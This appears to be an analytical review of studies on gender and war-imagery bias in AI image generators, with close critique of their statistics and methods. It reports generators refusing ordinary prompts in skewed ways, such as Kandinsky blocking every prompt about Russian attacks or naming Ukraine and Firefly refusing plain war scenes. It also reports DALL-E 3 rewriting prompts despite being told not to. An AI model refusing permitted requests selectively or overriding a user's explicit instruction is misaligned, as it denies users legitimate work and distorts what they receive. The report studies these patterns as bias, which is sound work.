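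One adjective is weak evidence for conclusions about competence in general. "Competent person" is also a formal term in American workplace-safety rules for someone who can spot hazards and has the authority to correct them, so some pictures captioned with it may show men on building sites. However, Weinmann and colleagues cite earlier work by two of the team on Midjourney images of scientists from 2023, in which adjectives related to competence also produced more men than adjectives related to warmth. This makes it less likely that the 2025 result is specific to one phrase.

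### Nine times the odds

Weinmann and colleagues report an odds ratio of 9.03 for "competent" and write that a man was 9.03 times more likely to appear. The second claim can't be right, because men made up 26.6 percent of the images for "person", and nine times that is about 240 percent.

The odds that an image shows a man are the number of men divided by the number of women, while the probability is the number of men divided by the total number of images.

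Odds for "person": 51 / 141 = 0.362

Odds for "competent person": 147 / 45 = 3.267

Odds ratio: 3.267 / 0.362 = 9.03

Probability ratio: (147 / 192) / (51 / 192) = 2.88

A man was therefore about 2.9 times as likely to appear when the prompt included "competent". Odds are calculated by dividing by the number of people without the outcome, and probabilities by dividing by the total. These numbers are nearly equal when the outcome is rare, so odds ratios and probability ratios are too. Here the outcome is common, so the two ratios differ. The odds ratio is correct, but the sentence that interprets it is wrong.

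Pooling the three generators also hides how much they differ. The odds ratio is 2.4 for DALL-E 3 and 7.4 for Midjourney. For SDXL it has no finite value, because the calculation divides by a count of women that is zero. The probability ratios are 1.4, 3.7 and 8, respectively.

### Faces, smiles and tilted heads

To study how the generators portray women and men, the researchers made another 768 portraits with the prompts "a man" and "a woman". This gave them equal numbers of men and women and avoided the problem that nurses may look down because of their work. However, a generator may pose a woman differently when the prompt specifies her gender, so these results may not carry over to gender-neutral prompts.

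Facial prominence is the share of a picture that the face fills, and it can affect how competent a person seems. Psychologists call the tendency to show men with greater facial prominence "face-ism", and research since the 1980s has found it in paintings, press photographs and advertisements. Weinmann and colleagues used software to locate points on each face, then divided the face's area by the image's area. Men averaged 0.13 and women 0.10, a moderate difference. If one man and one woman were picked at random, the man's face would fill more of its image about two times in three. The gap was largest in DALL-E 3, somewhat smaller in Midjourney and absent in SDXL, which tended to frame everyone tightly.

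The researchers planned to count smiles, but the counts were useless. Everyone smiled in the DALL-E 3 portraits, as did 97 percent of people in SDXL's, while only two of Midjourney's 256 people smiled. The researchers instead measured how strongly people smiled in DALL-E 3 and SDXL. They drew a triangle between the two corners of the mouth and the midpoint between the lips, then averaged the angles at the corners, so a flat mouth scores 0 degrees. Women averaged 16.6 degrees and men 14.0, with a similar gap in both generators.

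The researchers chose this measure after the planned one had failed, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered test, although the gap is far too large to be due to chance. An audit that only counted smiles would have found no difference between men and women in DALL-E 3. Each generator also seems to have a house style that matters more than gender, since men in DALL-E 3 always smile and women in Midjourney almost never do.

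Head canting is a sideways tilt. Sun and colleagues measured a downward tilt in DALL-E 2, so this study neither confirms nor contradicts their finding. Women's heads tilted by 7.7 degrees on average and men's by 5.6. The gender gap was largest in DALL-E 3, small in SDXL and not statistically significant in Midjourney. The choice of generator accounted for roughly 40 percent of the variation, again more than gender did. Weinmann and colleagues interpret both tilting and smiling as signs of low dominance, but they did not ask viewers how dominant the people in these portraits seemed.

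### Did providers' corrections cause the surplus of women?

Weinmann and colleagues suggest that women outnumbered men for "person" and "warm person" because providers had taken measures against bias, and mention that OpenAI had announced such measures. They couldn't test this explanation because they had no images generated without the measures for comparison.

The paper's data fit the explanation poorly. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, whose corrections are well documented, generated almost equal numbers of women and men for "person". The surplus of women came from Midjourney and SDXL. Users can run SDXL without a hidden prompt-rewriting step, though a hosted service may add one. A correction that added women would presumably also affect "competent person", for which SDXL generated no women.

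A surplus of women can also arise before a provider corrects for diversity. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that people in images from an early trial tended to be white, young and female. Trial users may have asked for women more often, but OpenAI describes this tendency as the model's default and says DALL-E 2 had similar biases. The company only later tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts to specify more diverse people. OpenAI's filters on sexual and violent training images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, and its earlier decision to loosen the filters may have contributed to the surplus.

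The kind of picture more likely explains the surplus of women. Weinmann and colleagues note that colour portraits may be associated with women, and generators that draw mostly women in portraits draw mostly men in pictures of people at work. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, 81 percent of SDXL's images of 20 occupations showed men. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave just the name of the job, and women are the majority in most of those 11. An inexpensive test would be to run SDXL on a private computer with "a portrait of a person", "a photo of a person" and "a person at work", and see whether the surplus depends on the word "portrait".

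### Opposite results from DALL-E 3

Rewriting prompts can nevertheless change the gender balance substantially. Hammad and Sowah's *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested 30 professions on DALL-E 3, SDXL, Stable Cascade (a related open model) and Meta's Emu. They used DALL-E 3 through its API, the interface for programmers, and it produced more women than men for 28 of the 30. Women made up 82 percent of its surgeons and 78 percent of its chief executives, whereas SDXL's surgeons were 98 percent men and its chief executives were all men. Hammad and Sowah describe Emu as more balanced, but 98 percent of its chief executives were men and 82 percent of its nurses were women.

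The API also returned the rewritten prompts. "A Doctor" became a description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When Hammad and Sowah added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the system still rewrote it, this time as a Middle Eastern man in his 40s. So the rewriting step was choosing the doctor's gender before the image model ran. Hammad and Sowah did not count how many rewritten prompts specified a woman, so it is unclear how much of the surplus of women came from this step. Their exact percentages also need some caution, because they report 50 images per profession, and 65 percent women among AI researchers would be 32.5 images.

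*The Digital Mirror* found nearly the reverse in images made with DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024. Its researchers used ChatGPT instead of the API and asked for images of 85 occupations from Finnish statistics. Only 39 of the 311 usable images, or 12.5 percent, showed women. The share was only 47 percent for occupations where more than 90 percent of Finnish workers are women, and 3 percent for gender-balanced occupations. This looks like a male default rather than an exaggeration of real imbalances. The researchers also asked for students and professors in 11 fields, and DALL-E 3 drew one woman among 43 students and one among 43 professors.

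The other generator in that study, Ideogram, showed little representational bias when measured against the Finnish workforce. Women made up 98 percent of its images for occupations with over 90 percent women, 48 percent for balanced ones and 8 percent for those with under 10 percent women. But it showed clear presentational bias, as 45 percent of its men had wrinkles or grey hair, compared with 19 percent of its women.

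The two studies used different prompts, and DALL-E 3 may have changed between them, but how the researchers accessed the model probably explains much of the difference in results. OpenAI found 14 percent women when it tested DALL-E 3 on images of individuals through a chat model. That is close to the 12.5 percent that other researchers found through ChatGPT and far from the results through the API. Weinmann and colleagues used Bing, which puts its own software between the user and the model. An audit of DALL-E 3 therefore has to state how the researchers accessed it, because results from one access method may not apply to another.

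### OpenAI's and Google's generators since 2025

Recent systems from OpenAI and Google have opposite gender defaults when a prompt doesn't specify a job. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, with four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable. Each prompt also contained the word "photorealistic", and each system produced 400 images per prompt. The table gives the share of women in those images.

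| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

With 400 images per prompt, the margin of error is at most about 5 points, so chance can't explain the gaps between the two systems or between GPT Image 1.5's prompts. GPT Image 1.5's overall figure of 29.4 percent is nearly meaningless because it depends on which prompts the researcher included; leaving out "someone" would lower it to 15 percent. Nano Banana's skew toward women varies much less between prompts. The average apparent age was 26.5 years for Nano Banana's people and 31.7 for GPT Image 1.5's.

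Balestri used a program called DeepFace to label gender. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compared the same program with one human reviewer on Stable Diffusion images, and their labels matched on 48 of 50. Errors at that rate could not produce a 64-point gap between two systems.

Gauri Sood, a Harvard student, independently found the same contrast in a thesis on Nano Banana and the earlier GPT-Image-1. According to Harvard College's *Thesis Investigates AI-Image Bias*, the prompt "render a realistic image of a human" typically produced a young white man from OpenAI's model and a young white woman from Google's. Sood also adapted verbalized sampling, a method in which the user asks a model to list several possible answers with their probabilities, and the people in the images became much more varied. The model can evidently draw a wider range of people than it does by default, so a lack of variety in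 the training data can't be the whole explanation.

Prompts that name jobs produce different results. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* tested 75 occupations in July 2025, with one image per occupation from each system. The table gives the share of men for four of the systems.

| System | Stereotypically male jobs | Jobs without a strong stereotype | Stereotypically female jobs | All jobs |
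|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 96% | 88% | 16% | 66.7% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 96% | 44% | 16% | 52.0% |
| Runway Gen-4 | 96% | 40% | 4% | 46.7% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64% | 44% | 37.5% | 48.6% |

The averages in the last column do not show the stereotyping in Imagen 4 and Gen-4. Gen-4 drew the smallest share of men of all 13 systems, but it exaggerated real gender imbalances in occupations the most. GPT Image 1 was as stereotyped as Imagen 4 in the most strongly stereotyped jobs, and it also drew mostly men in jobs with no strong stereotype.

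Nova Canvas had by far the smallest gap between male and female jobs. The study reports that this gap was not statistically significant, but with about 25 images per group, the test could easily miss a real difference of 26 points. The author works for Aymara, the company behind the evaluation software, so it would be useful for others to repeat the result. Nova Canvas's result still suggests that a commercial generator doesn't have to draw nearly all engineers as men.

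*Newer Is Not Fairer* compares GPT-Image-1 with older Stable Diffusion models on just five jobs, with 20 images each. The researchers chose those jobs because Stable Diffusion's images were most stereotyped there, so almost any other generator would tend to look less biased on them. GPT-Image-1 did look less biased. It drew men for 80 percent of programmers, compared with 97 to 100 percent in the older models, although all of its construction workers were men.

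OpenAI's own figures from March 2025 show the same pattern of one-sided results. When prompted for an individual, the GPT-4o generator produced men 79 percent of the time overall. OpenAI also measured the gender balance for each prompt with an entropy score, which runs from 0 (all one gender) to 1 (an even split). The score would have been about 0.74 if every prompt had produced 79 percent men, but it was 0.27, which means that most prompts produced nearly all men or nearly all women. Results for groups, such as "three construction workers", were much more balanced, with 44 percent women and an entropy of 0.95.

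OpenAI wrote at the time that it would work to raise these scores for gender. Its September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports results for violence, sexual content, hate and several other categories but includes no figures on gender, so it doesn't show whether the newer system still draws men four times out of five.

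## Soldiers and civilians in images of the war in Ukraine

Users who ask image generators for pictures of the war in Ukraine mostly get soldiers. Laba, Roman and Parmelee (2025), in *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war*, studied 200 images they made with three systems on 29 August 2024. People appear in 156 of the images, and soldiers in 103 of those (66 percent). The soldiers are mostly male, adult and conventionally attractive. Ruined buildings are common, but the researchers report that death, injury, and the suffering of children and refugees are often missing, and they call this a sanitised view of the war. Critics had also called "All Eyes on Rafah", a viral image of tents in Gaza, sanitised.

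Most soldiers on both sides of the war in Ukraine are men, so a lack of women in AI-generated images of soldiers is weaker evidence of gender bias than a lack of women in images of surgeons. The imbalance between soldiers and civilians in images of the war is more important.

Laba had found something similar in a smaller study, *Engine for the imagination?* (2024), which gave Midjourney three short prompts. One named the first day of the invasion and another its 500th day, during Ukraine's counteroffensive. As Brookes recounts in *Truth claims and trace* (2025), the images for the two dates were very similar, and their fighters and ruins could have belonged to almost any recent war. The third prompt, about Ukraine's future after the war, produced either men looking out over ruins with their backs to the viewer or young women facing the viewer. Because the study tested only Midjourney, it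 couldn't show whether other generators do the same.

### Twenty-three prompts and many refusals

The 2025 study used 23 prompts in four groups.

| Group | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7 | "Depict a scene from the Russia-Ukraine war" |
| Russian identity | 7 | "Show the resilience of the Russian people during the Russia-Ukraine war" |
| Ukrainian identity | 7 | "As a Ukrainian, depict a scene from Russia's invasion of Ukraine" |
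| Hypothetical | 2 | "Generate a movie poster about the Russia-Ukraine war" |

Each identity prompt contains a single phrase meant to bias the image. One Russian prompt, for instance, uses the Russian government's term for the invasion, "special military operation". Some prompts in the first three groups are for images of Presidents Zelensky and Putin.

The researchers used Midjourney 6.1, Adobe Firefly Image 3 and Stable Diffusion. For Stable Diffusion, they give only the label "DPM++ 2M Karras", which is the name of a sampler, the procedure that removes noise step by step. The label doesn't identify the version of the model, so nobody could repeat that part of the study exactly.

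Stable Diffusion produced 88 of the 200 images, Midjourney 72 and Firefly 40, because the systems refused different prompts. Midjourney refused five prompts, all about the two presidents. Firefly refused more than half, including a plain request for a scene from the war and all but one of the neutral prompts. Makhortykh and Bareikytė found in *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) that Kandinsky, a Russian generator, refused all prompts containing the word "Ukraine".

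The generators seem to have produced four images per prompt, but the totals don't quite match. Midjourney's 72 images fit the 18 prompts it accepted. Stable Diffusion's 88 would fit 22 prompts, although the researchers write that it produced images for all 23. Firefly's 40 would fit ten, but the researchers list only eight successful prompts, and they print a Firefly picture for a prompt missing from the list. These small discrepancies make it impossible to tell exactly which prompts the pooled percentages are based on.

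The refusals also affect the findings. Stable Diffusion has more than twice Firefly's weight in every overall figure, and Firefly's images come largely from the Ukrainian and hypothetical prompts. Firefly produced 18 of the 28 images with a Ukrainian flag. Such images made up 45 percent of its output, compared with 6 percent for the other two systems together. Some of that gap must reflect which prompts Firefly refused.

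Laba and colleagues observe that, in a sample of only 20 images of the two presidents, the generators often showed Zelensky in close-up and Putin mainly from further away, which may make viewers feel warmer toward Zelensky. Judging by the list of refusals, all the pictures of Putin came from Stable Diffusion, while those of Zelensky came from both Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The difference in framing could therefore be due to differences between the generators.

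### Soldiers, ruins and long shots

Two people used 35 test images to develop the coding scheme, which has 11 attributes. Five describe the people: whether there are any, how many, what kind (such as soldiers or civilians), and their dominant gender and age. The other six are the apparent distance between viewer and subject, the camera angle, the setting, cultural references such as flags and landmarks, the emotional tone, and whether the scene is static or shows action.

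Agreement between the coders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.8 for the presence, number and distance of people, but between 0.41 and 0.60 for gender, camera angle, cultural references and tone. The moderate agreement on gender is surprising because the two coders in Weinmann and colleagues' study of portraits never disagreed. Helmets, long shots and mixed groups probably make gender harder to judge. Every kappa was statistically significant, which Laba and colleagues treat as a sign of reliable coding, but significance shows only that two coders agreed more than they would by chance. The kappa for a twelfth attribute, which the researchers dropped for poor agreement, was also significant.

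Of the 200 images, 87 were sombre in tone, 73 undefined, 28 tense and 12 peaceful. However, the percentages printed for undefined and peaceful images, 39.5% and 3%, correspond to 79 and 6 images. Both sets of figures add up to 200, so the error could be in either the counts or the percentages, but peaceful images are rare in both.

Backgrounds were mixed or barely visible in 40.5 percent of the images. Another 35.5 percent showed scenes of destruction, 10.5 percent active combat, 9.5 percent peaceful nature, which Firefly favoured, and 4 percent maps. Only 55 images showed people or things in action, and 75 showed their subject in a long shot. The soldiers and civilians tend to gaze at the ruins without strong emotion. Laba and colleagues suggest that such framing encourages viewers to analyse the war more than to feel for the people in it. Their reading of the composition is reasonable,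 but they didn't ask any viewers.

Nearly all the destruction in the images is in towns and cities, which the researchers consider a misrepresentation because the war is also being fought in the countryside. Makhortykh and Bareikytė, however, limited their own audit to cities because they regard the fighting since 2022 as predominantly urban. Even if a generator represented the war perfectly, its pictures of destruction would show cities more often than the countryside, because cities have more buildings to destroy. A better test would count farms, forests and trenches in all the images, including those without ruins.

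The two hypothetical prompts, for a film poster and a book cover, gave somewhat different results. Every image contained people, usually in small groups at the centre, and the gender balance was more even. Soldiers were still the most common subjects. Midjourney showed some of them in the epaulettes, sashes and high collars of nineteenth-century officers. More than 60 percent of these images included a Ukrainian flag that the researchers hadn't asked for.

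### What changed with a Russian or Ukrainian viewpoint

Prompts written from a Ukrainian viewpoint produced images with more destruction and, to a lesser extent, more harm to civilians. Prompts written from a Russian viewpoint tended to produce images that played down destruction and showed resilience or neutral scenes. Results also varied by generator; when asked to show the resilience of the Russian people, Firefly drew peaceful civilians while Midjourney drew ruins.

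This is some evidence that generators produce images that fit the account of the war implied by the prompt, but the design can't establish how strong the effect is. "Invasion" and "special military operation" describe the event differently, so a change in the picture might come from those words rather than the user's stated nationality. Firefly, the system most likely to draw peaceful scenes, also produced images for more of the Ukrainian prompts than the Russian ones, which would tend to hide the effect in the pooled images.

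The flag counts are even less informative. Laba and colleagues report Russian flags in two of 28 images from Russian prompts, and Ukrainian flags in four of 28, a difference that could easily be chance. The 28 also can't be all the images from Russian prompts, because Midjourney and Stable Diffusion alone must have produced more than 40.

Some difference between images of Ukrainian and Russian civilians would be accurate, because most of the destruction in this war is in Ukraine. A generator that puts Ukrainian civilians among ruins and Russian civilians in intact streets is therefore not necessarily biased. It would be more worrying if the same Ukrainian city looked intact when the prompt specified Russian civilians and destroyed when it specified Ukrainian ones. An auditor could test for this by naming a city and a date in the prompt, changing only the nationality, and generating a large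 batch of images with each system.

### Nobody counted the dead

None of the 11 coded attributes covers death or injury, so the study's best-known finding, that generators leave these out, is based on the researchers' observation of all the images and not on a count. They write in the abstract that the images "often" exclude death, injury and suffering, but in the conclusion they write "consistently". They also publish no figures for their observations about children and refugees, and the code for dominant age would miss a child standing among adults. There is no code for attractiveness either.

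Even so, casualties are probably rare in these images, since two people examining 200 pictures would be unlikely to miss many bodies. But "rare" could mean none or five, and the difference matters for any comparison with the press.

The study tested what generators draw by default, not what they can draw. The prompts were fairly abstract, and a prompt for "a scene" from the war doesn't mention wounded people. A system might leave out the wounded because its training pictures rarely show them, because the provider filtered such pictures out, or because a safety check steers the output away from them. Laba and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell at which stage the omission happens.

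They do look at the providers' rules. Midjourney told users to avoid "visually shocking or disturbing content", and Adobe advised against "graphic violence or gore". They found no such restriction in the terms for Stable Diffusion, but the terms they cite come from a website that misspells "diffusion" in its name and does not appear to belong to Stability AI, the company behind the model. Stable Diffusion would still be the best system for investigating the cause, because researchers can run it without a provider's filters, ask it directly for casualties, and search the training data of its early versions for war photographs.

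### Are news photographs any less sanitised?

Laba and colleagues say the generated images differ sharply from press photographs, which they describe as often graphic. The studies they cite in support are about other conflicts. Fahmy's 2010 study covered the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the war in Afghanistan, Parry's 2010 study covered the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, and Hussain and Fahmy looked at Twitter images of a 2018 terrorist attack in Pakistan.

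Their literature review also includes two studies of the war in Ukraine, with very different results. Young and Omosun compared an American, a British, a Ukrainian and a Russian outlet. Fernández-Castrillo and Ramos's *Post-Photojournalism* (2025) sampled 17,546 articles from the newspapers Rossiyskaya Gazeta and Ukrayinska Pravda from the first six months of the full-scale invasion.

| Study | Pictures | What the researchers counted | Share |
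|---|---|---|---|
| Fahmy | US and Saudi-owned newspapers, 9/11 and Afghanistan | Graphic images of varying intensity | 30–40% |
| Parry | British newspapers, Israel and Lebanon | Graphic images, including mourning, coffins and covered bodies | 23–30% |
| Hussain and Fahmy | Twitter, attack in Pakistan | Death | 33% |
| Hussain and Fahmy | Twitter, attack in Pakistan | Injury | Nearly 11% |
| Young and Omosun | *New York Times* and a Ukrainian outlet, Ukraine | Injured Ukrainian civilians | Under 3% |
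| Young and Omosun | *The Guardian* and a Russian outlet, Ukraine | Injured Ukrainian civilians | None |
| *Post-Photojournalism* | Russian and Ukrainian newspapers, Ukraine | Wounded or dead people | 1–2% |

Suppose none of the 200 generated images showed a dead or injured person. That result would be practically impossible if the true share were 25 percent, as in the British coverage of Lebanon. Its chance would be a little under 2 percent if the true share were 2 percent, and about 13 percent if it were 1 percent. The generated images would then be far more sanitised than newspaper coverage of some earlier wars, but hard to distinguish from Russian and Ukrainian newspaper coverage of this one. The calculation treats the images as independent, but images from the same prompt resemble each other, so a run without casualties is somewhat more likely than these figures suggest.

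The figures of zero for the press are also imprecise. *Perspectives of invasion* (Yaroshenko, 2025) describes what appears to be Young and Omosun's study and gives its sample as 446 articles from four outlets. With roughly 110 pictures per outlet, the study could find no injured civilians even if their true share were almost 3 percent.

Editors also choose whose suffering to show. Young and Omosun found injured soldiers in the two Western newspapers but none in the Ukrainian or Russian outlet, and suggest that the Ukrainian outlet may have wanted to avoid demoralising its readers. Griffin's 2004 study of American coverage of the Gulf and Iraq wars found pictures of dead enemies but never of dead American soldiers. A generator trained on such pictures could reproduce this bias, and researchers would not detect it if they counted casualties without recording their nationality.

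Other evidence suggests that more graphic pictures of Ukraine did circulate. According to an article in The Conversation, mainstream journalists were less reluctant than usual to show the dead, and more such images appeared than in any earlier crisis. This is compatible with the low percentages, because a small share of a very large number of pictures can still be a record number. The share may also depend on the outlet and the month, since the killings of civilians in Bucha in March 2022 led to unusually graphic coverage.

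### Too many soldiers

There is better evidence that generators show too many soldiers than that they show too few casualties. Nagy-Béni (2025), in *Agonised, localized and politicized*, coded 480 lead images from CNN and Euronews articles about the war, ten per month from each site over two years. People involved on the battlefield, mainly soldiers but also a few firefighters, appeared in 94 of them, or about 20 percent. Soldiers appeared in 103 of the 200 generated images, or 51.5 percent.

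Part of that gap arises because many of the articles were about diplomacy or aid, and 163 of the lead images showed politicians, experts or newsreaders. Without those images, the share of soldiers and firefighters rises to 30 percent, still well below the generators' figure. Victims appeared in 69 of the 480 images, or 14 percent, but Nagy-Béni counts people standing unhurt outside a ruined home as victims and notes that the dead and injured were scarce. Laba and colleagues publish no comparable total for civilians in the generated images.

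Whether the generators overrepresent ruins depends on which outlet they are compared with. They set 35.5 percent of their images in scenes of destruction. Rubble appeared in 33 percent of photographs in the *New York Times*, 42 percent in *The Guardian*, 14 percent in the Ukrainian outlet and 2 percent in the Russian one. The generators are closest to the Western newspapers on this measure, as would be expected if their training pictures came largely from English-language sources. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since the studies defined their categories differently.

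### What a matched comparison would need

A fair test would compare generated images with published photographs of the same events. Researchers could take several hundred news pictures of the war, write a plain description of the event behind each one, and use these descriptions as prompts. A missile strike on an apartment block, for example, would then have both a real and a generated picture, so differences in subject matter couldn't explain the result. The description would have to name the event without describing the photograph, because a prompt that mentions a body tests whether the model follows instructions more than what it depicts by default.

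The same coders would apply the same categories to both sets, with separate codes for visible bodies, covered bodies, wounds and mourning. Parry's figure of 23 to 30 percent includes coffins and grief, so a generated image of a weeping widow would count under that definition but not under a stricter one. Pictures of people about to die also need their own code. El Damanhoury, Lokmanoglu and colleagues report in *International media coverage of the 2023 Gaza War* that Western outlets tend to use them instead of pictures of corpses. Refusals to generate an image would have to count as results. Asking for photorealistic images would help, because Stable Diffusion sometimes drew maps and Firefly's images looked like cartoons.

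Measuring how often casualties appear requires large samples if they are rare. To rule out that casualties appear in 1 percent of images, researchers would need about 300 independent images with none. To reliably distinguish a share of 1 percent from one of 2 percent, they would need more than 2,000 images in each group.

Even then, published photographs are only one possible standard. For *Ethical Principles in the Portrayal of Death and Suffering* (2025), Raippalinna, Mononen and colleagues interviewed 26 Finnish photographers who had worked in Ukraine. Newsrooms decide what to cover, photographers decide what to shoot and send, and editors decide what to publish. Each of them may leave out suffering, sometimes out of respect for the people pictured and sometimes for lack of time, money or access. Several interviewees thought the usual limits on showing violence were too strict and distorted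 the public's idea of the war. An image generator that matched newspaper photographs exactly could therefore still sanitise the war, as newspapers do.

### The claim about numb viewers

Laba and colleagues warn that sanitised images may desensitise viewers, making them less sympathetic to victims and less willing to help. They did not test this, but draw on cultivation theory, which holds that repeated exposure to consistent media messages shapes what people believe. They acknowledge that such a claim needs more evidence than an analysis of images.

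Their explanation also fits the images poorly. Desensitisation normally means that people react less to violence after seeing a lot of it, and Laba and colleagues link it to repeated exposure to violent media, but most of their images show no violence. If such pictures do harm, it may be because viewers never learn how bad the war is. A single real photograph might correct that ignorance, but it would have less effect on viewers who had become numb to violence.

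One study they cite for the claim, *When Media Violence Awakens our Better Nature* (Waddell, Bailey and colleagues, 2019), tested 60 people in a laboratory and found that those who had first seen unpleasant violence donated more to victims of real violence. Grizzard, Huang and colleagues ran two experiments with news footage of a mass execution by the Islamic State. More graphic versions provoked stronger anger and disgust, and these emotions predicted greater moral sensitivity and more support for military and humanitarian intervention.

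Both results suggest that leaving out the consequences of war could reduce support for victims. Neither shows that sanitised images make people less generous than seeing no images would. An experiment to test this would need to compare people who see generated images with casualties, people who see generated images without them, and people who see no images of the war. If the last two groups gave equally, the sanitised images would have neither increased nor reduced giving.

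## American and Russian image generators on the same Ukrainian cities

Laba and colleagues tested only Western image generators. Russia has its own, and Russian law forbids defaming the army, so a Russian system might show the war differently or refuse to show it. In the first two weeks of March 2024, Makhortykh and Bareikytė gave the same prompts about Ukrainian cities to the American generator Midjourney and to Kandinsky, which belongs to Sber, a bank majority-owned by the Russian state. Midjourney answered every prompt, while Kandinsky answered 51 percent and refused every prompt about a Russian attack.

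Both systems mostly drew ruins with few people, but the American one, not the Russian one, drew destroyed cities under Russian occupation as intact. The pictures therefore don't divide neatly by the generator's country of origin.

### Forty-one cities, three events, two actors

A typical prompt was "Generate a professional photo of the city of Avdiivka under attack by Russia". The researchers varied the city, the event and the actor. Their 41 cities fall into four groups: destroyed and occupied (such as Mariupol), occupied but mostly undamaged (Melitopol), damaged but either never occupied (Kharkiv) or since liberated (Kherson), and little affected (Lviv). Three events and two actors per city give 246 prompts per system (41 × 3 × 2), or 240 if the researchers used only the 40 cities in their appendix.

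The researchers included NATO, although it has not attacked, occupied or liberated any Ukrainian city, because Kremlin disinformation to the contrary might have entered the training data. They had also planned to include Ukraine as an actor, but dropped those prompts for both systems because Kandinsky blocked the word "Ukraine".

| End of the prompt | Did it happen? | Kandinsky's response |
|---|---|---|
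| "under attack by Russia" | Yes | Refused every prompt |
| "occupied by Russia" | Yes, in many of the cities | Drew at least some |
| "liberated by Russia" | No, this is the Kremlin's word for capture | Refused some, drew some |
| "under attack by NATO" | No | Refused many, drew some |
| "occupied by NATO" | No | Drew at least some |
| "liberated by NATO" | No | Drew at least some |

Without Ukraine as an actor, the grid leaves out real liberations, such as Ukraine's recapture of Kherson in November 2022. Only two of the six combinations describe real events, and Kandinsky always refused one of those two. The researchers could have kept the prompts with Ukraine as the actor for Midjourney alone. Those pictures would have shown whether a city "liberated by Ukraine" looks different from one "liberated by Russia".

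Midjourney generated images for every prompt, including those describing events that never happened, such as NATO attacking Kyiv and Russia occupying Lviv. Its perfect response rate is therefore not evidence of accuracy.

### How a refusal can hide an attacker

A filter against violence would explain only some of Kandinsky's refusals, since an attack is violent but an occupation need not be. Kandinsky refused about 120 of the 246 prompts, and only 82 prompts mention an attack. Even if it had refused all 82, nearly 40 refusals would remain among the prompts about occupation and liberation. A violence filter should also treat all attackers alike, but Kandinsky generated images of some attacks by NATO and none by Russia.

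The bias is in the pattern of Kandinsky's refusals, since a single refusal produces no picture and so doesn't misrepresent anyone. Kandinsky users could get a picture of NATO attacking Kyiv, which never happened, but not one of Russia's actual attack on the city.

The refusals have less practical effect than it might seem, because Kandinsky's pictures show few signs of war apart from ruined buildings. A user could ask for a ruined city with a different prompt and name Russia in the caption. The refusals mainly remove the link between the damage and the attacker, and do less to keep the damage out of the pictures.

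### State censorship or a cautious company?

Kandinsky refused to draw some cities "liberated by Russia" and drew some cities "occupied by Russia", including Mariupol and Kherson, so its refusals don't consistently match the Kremlin's account of the war. Makhortykh and Bareikytė note that some of the prompts it accepted may be illegal under Russia's law on defaming the army. Blocking the word "Ukraine" also prevents pictures that would flatter Russia.

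This pattern looks more like a company trying to stay out of trouble. Sber had already faced a complaint in April 2023, when Sergei Mironov, a party leader in the Russian parliament, objected that Kandinsky consistently made negative images of Russia, according to Reuters' *Zombie alert* (2023). The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that his examples included wrongly coloured Russian flags and a zombie-like creature for "I am a Z-patriot", a phrase used by supporters of the invasion. The Insider then saw the filter change. Requests for a naked Vladimir Putin, which had worked earlier that month, began to return a Russian flag, and 20 minutes later a meadow of flowers. Kandinsky still got the flag's colours wrong, even though Mironov had complained about them.

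An audit that counts only refusal messages would miss the meadow, just as it would miss a sanitised image.

Yandex, the Russian technology company behind a rival image generator called Shedevrum, is openly cautious with its chatbots. Its head of AI development, Alexander Kraynov, said that "avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now", because a bad answer would probably have led to a ban, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). He was replying to officials who wanted more answers, including the head of the presidential human rights council, who had complained that Russian chatbots would not discuss the killings in Bucha. Responding to prompts also carries risks, and in June 2025 another party leader promised to report Shedevrum to prosecutors after it drew a "Russian cosmonaut" with an American flag,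 according to www1.ru's *The "Shedevrum" neural network under scrutiny* (2025).

None of this is direct evidence about Sber's filter in March 2024, and self-protection is also partly an effect of state censorship, since the companies fear the state. Still, Kandinsky's refusals look more like self-protection than state direction. State direction should produce pictures that favour Russia, while a fearful company should crudely block whatever might cause a scandal.

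Western companies also block political subjects. Midjourney banned pictures of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and its founder said they could jeopardise access for people in China. An art project's team wrote on HackerNoon that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 rejected the word "Ukraine", though this is only one team's account. Dubow (2023), in *Why Putin’s Faith in Russia’s ‘Homegrown Midjourney’ Is Misplaced*, gave several systems the Russian phrase for "special military operation". ChatGPT and Shedevrum refused, while Kandinsky drew a generic modern soldier. ChatGPT also refused to show the 2013–14 Euromaidan protests as Russia sees them, on the grounds of neutrality. Dubow's article is an opinion piece with only five runs per prompt, but it shows that the Russian system was not always the stricter one.

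A larger test by Urman and colleagues had a similar result. DALL-E 3 refused half of the political prompts about Russia and 52 percent of those about Ukraine written in Ukrainian. Each figure is based on only 20 different prompts, though the researchers tried each one up to 25 times. Refusing prompts about the invaded country as often as those about the invader is less obviously partisan than Kandinsky's treatment of attacks, but it still leaves Ukrainians with fewer pictures of their own politics than Americans or Australians get. OpenAI's later GPT-Image-1.5 refused at most 20 percent of prompts in any category, with no strong skew between countries.

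### Ruined cities without people

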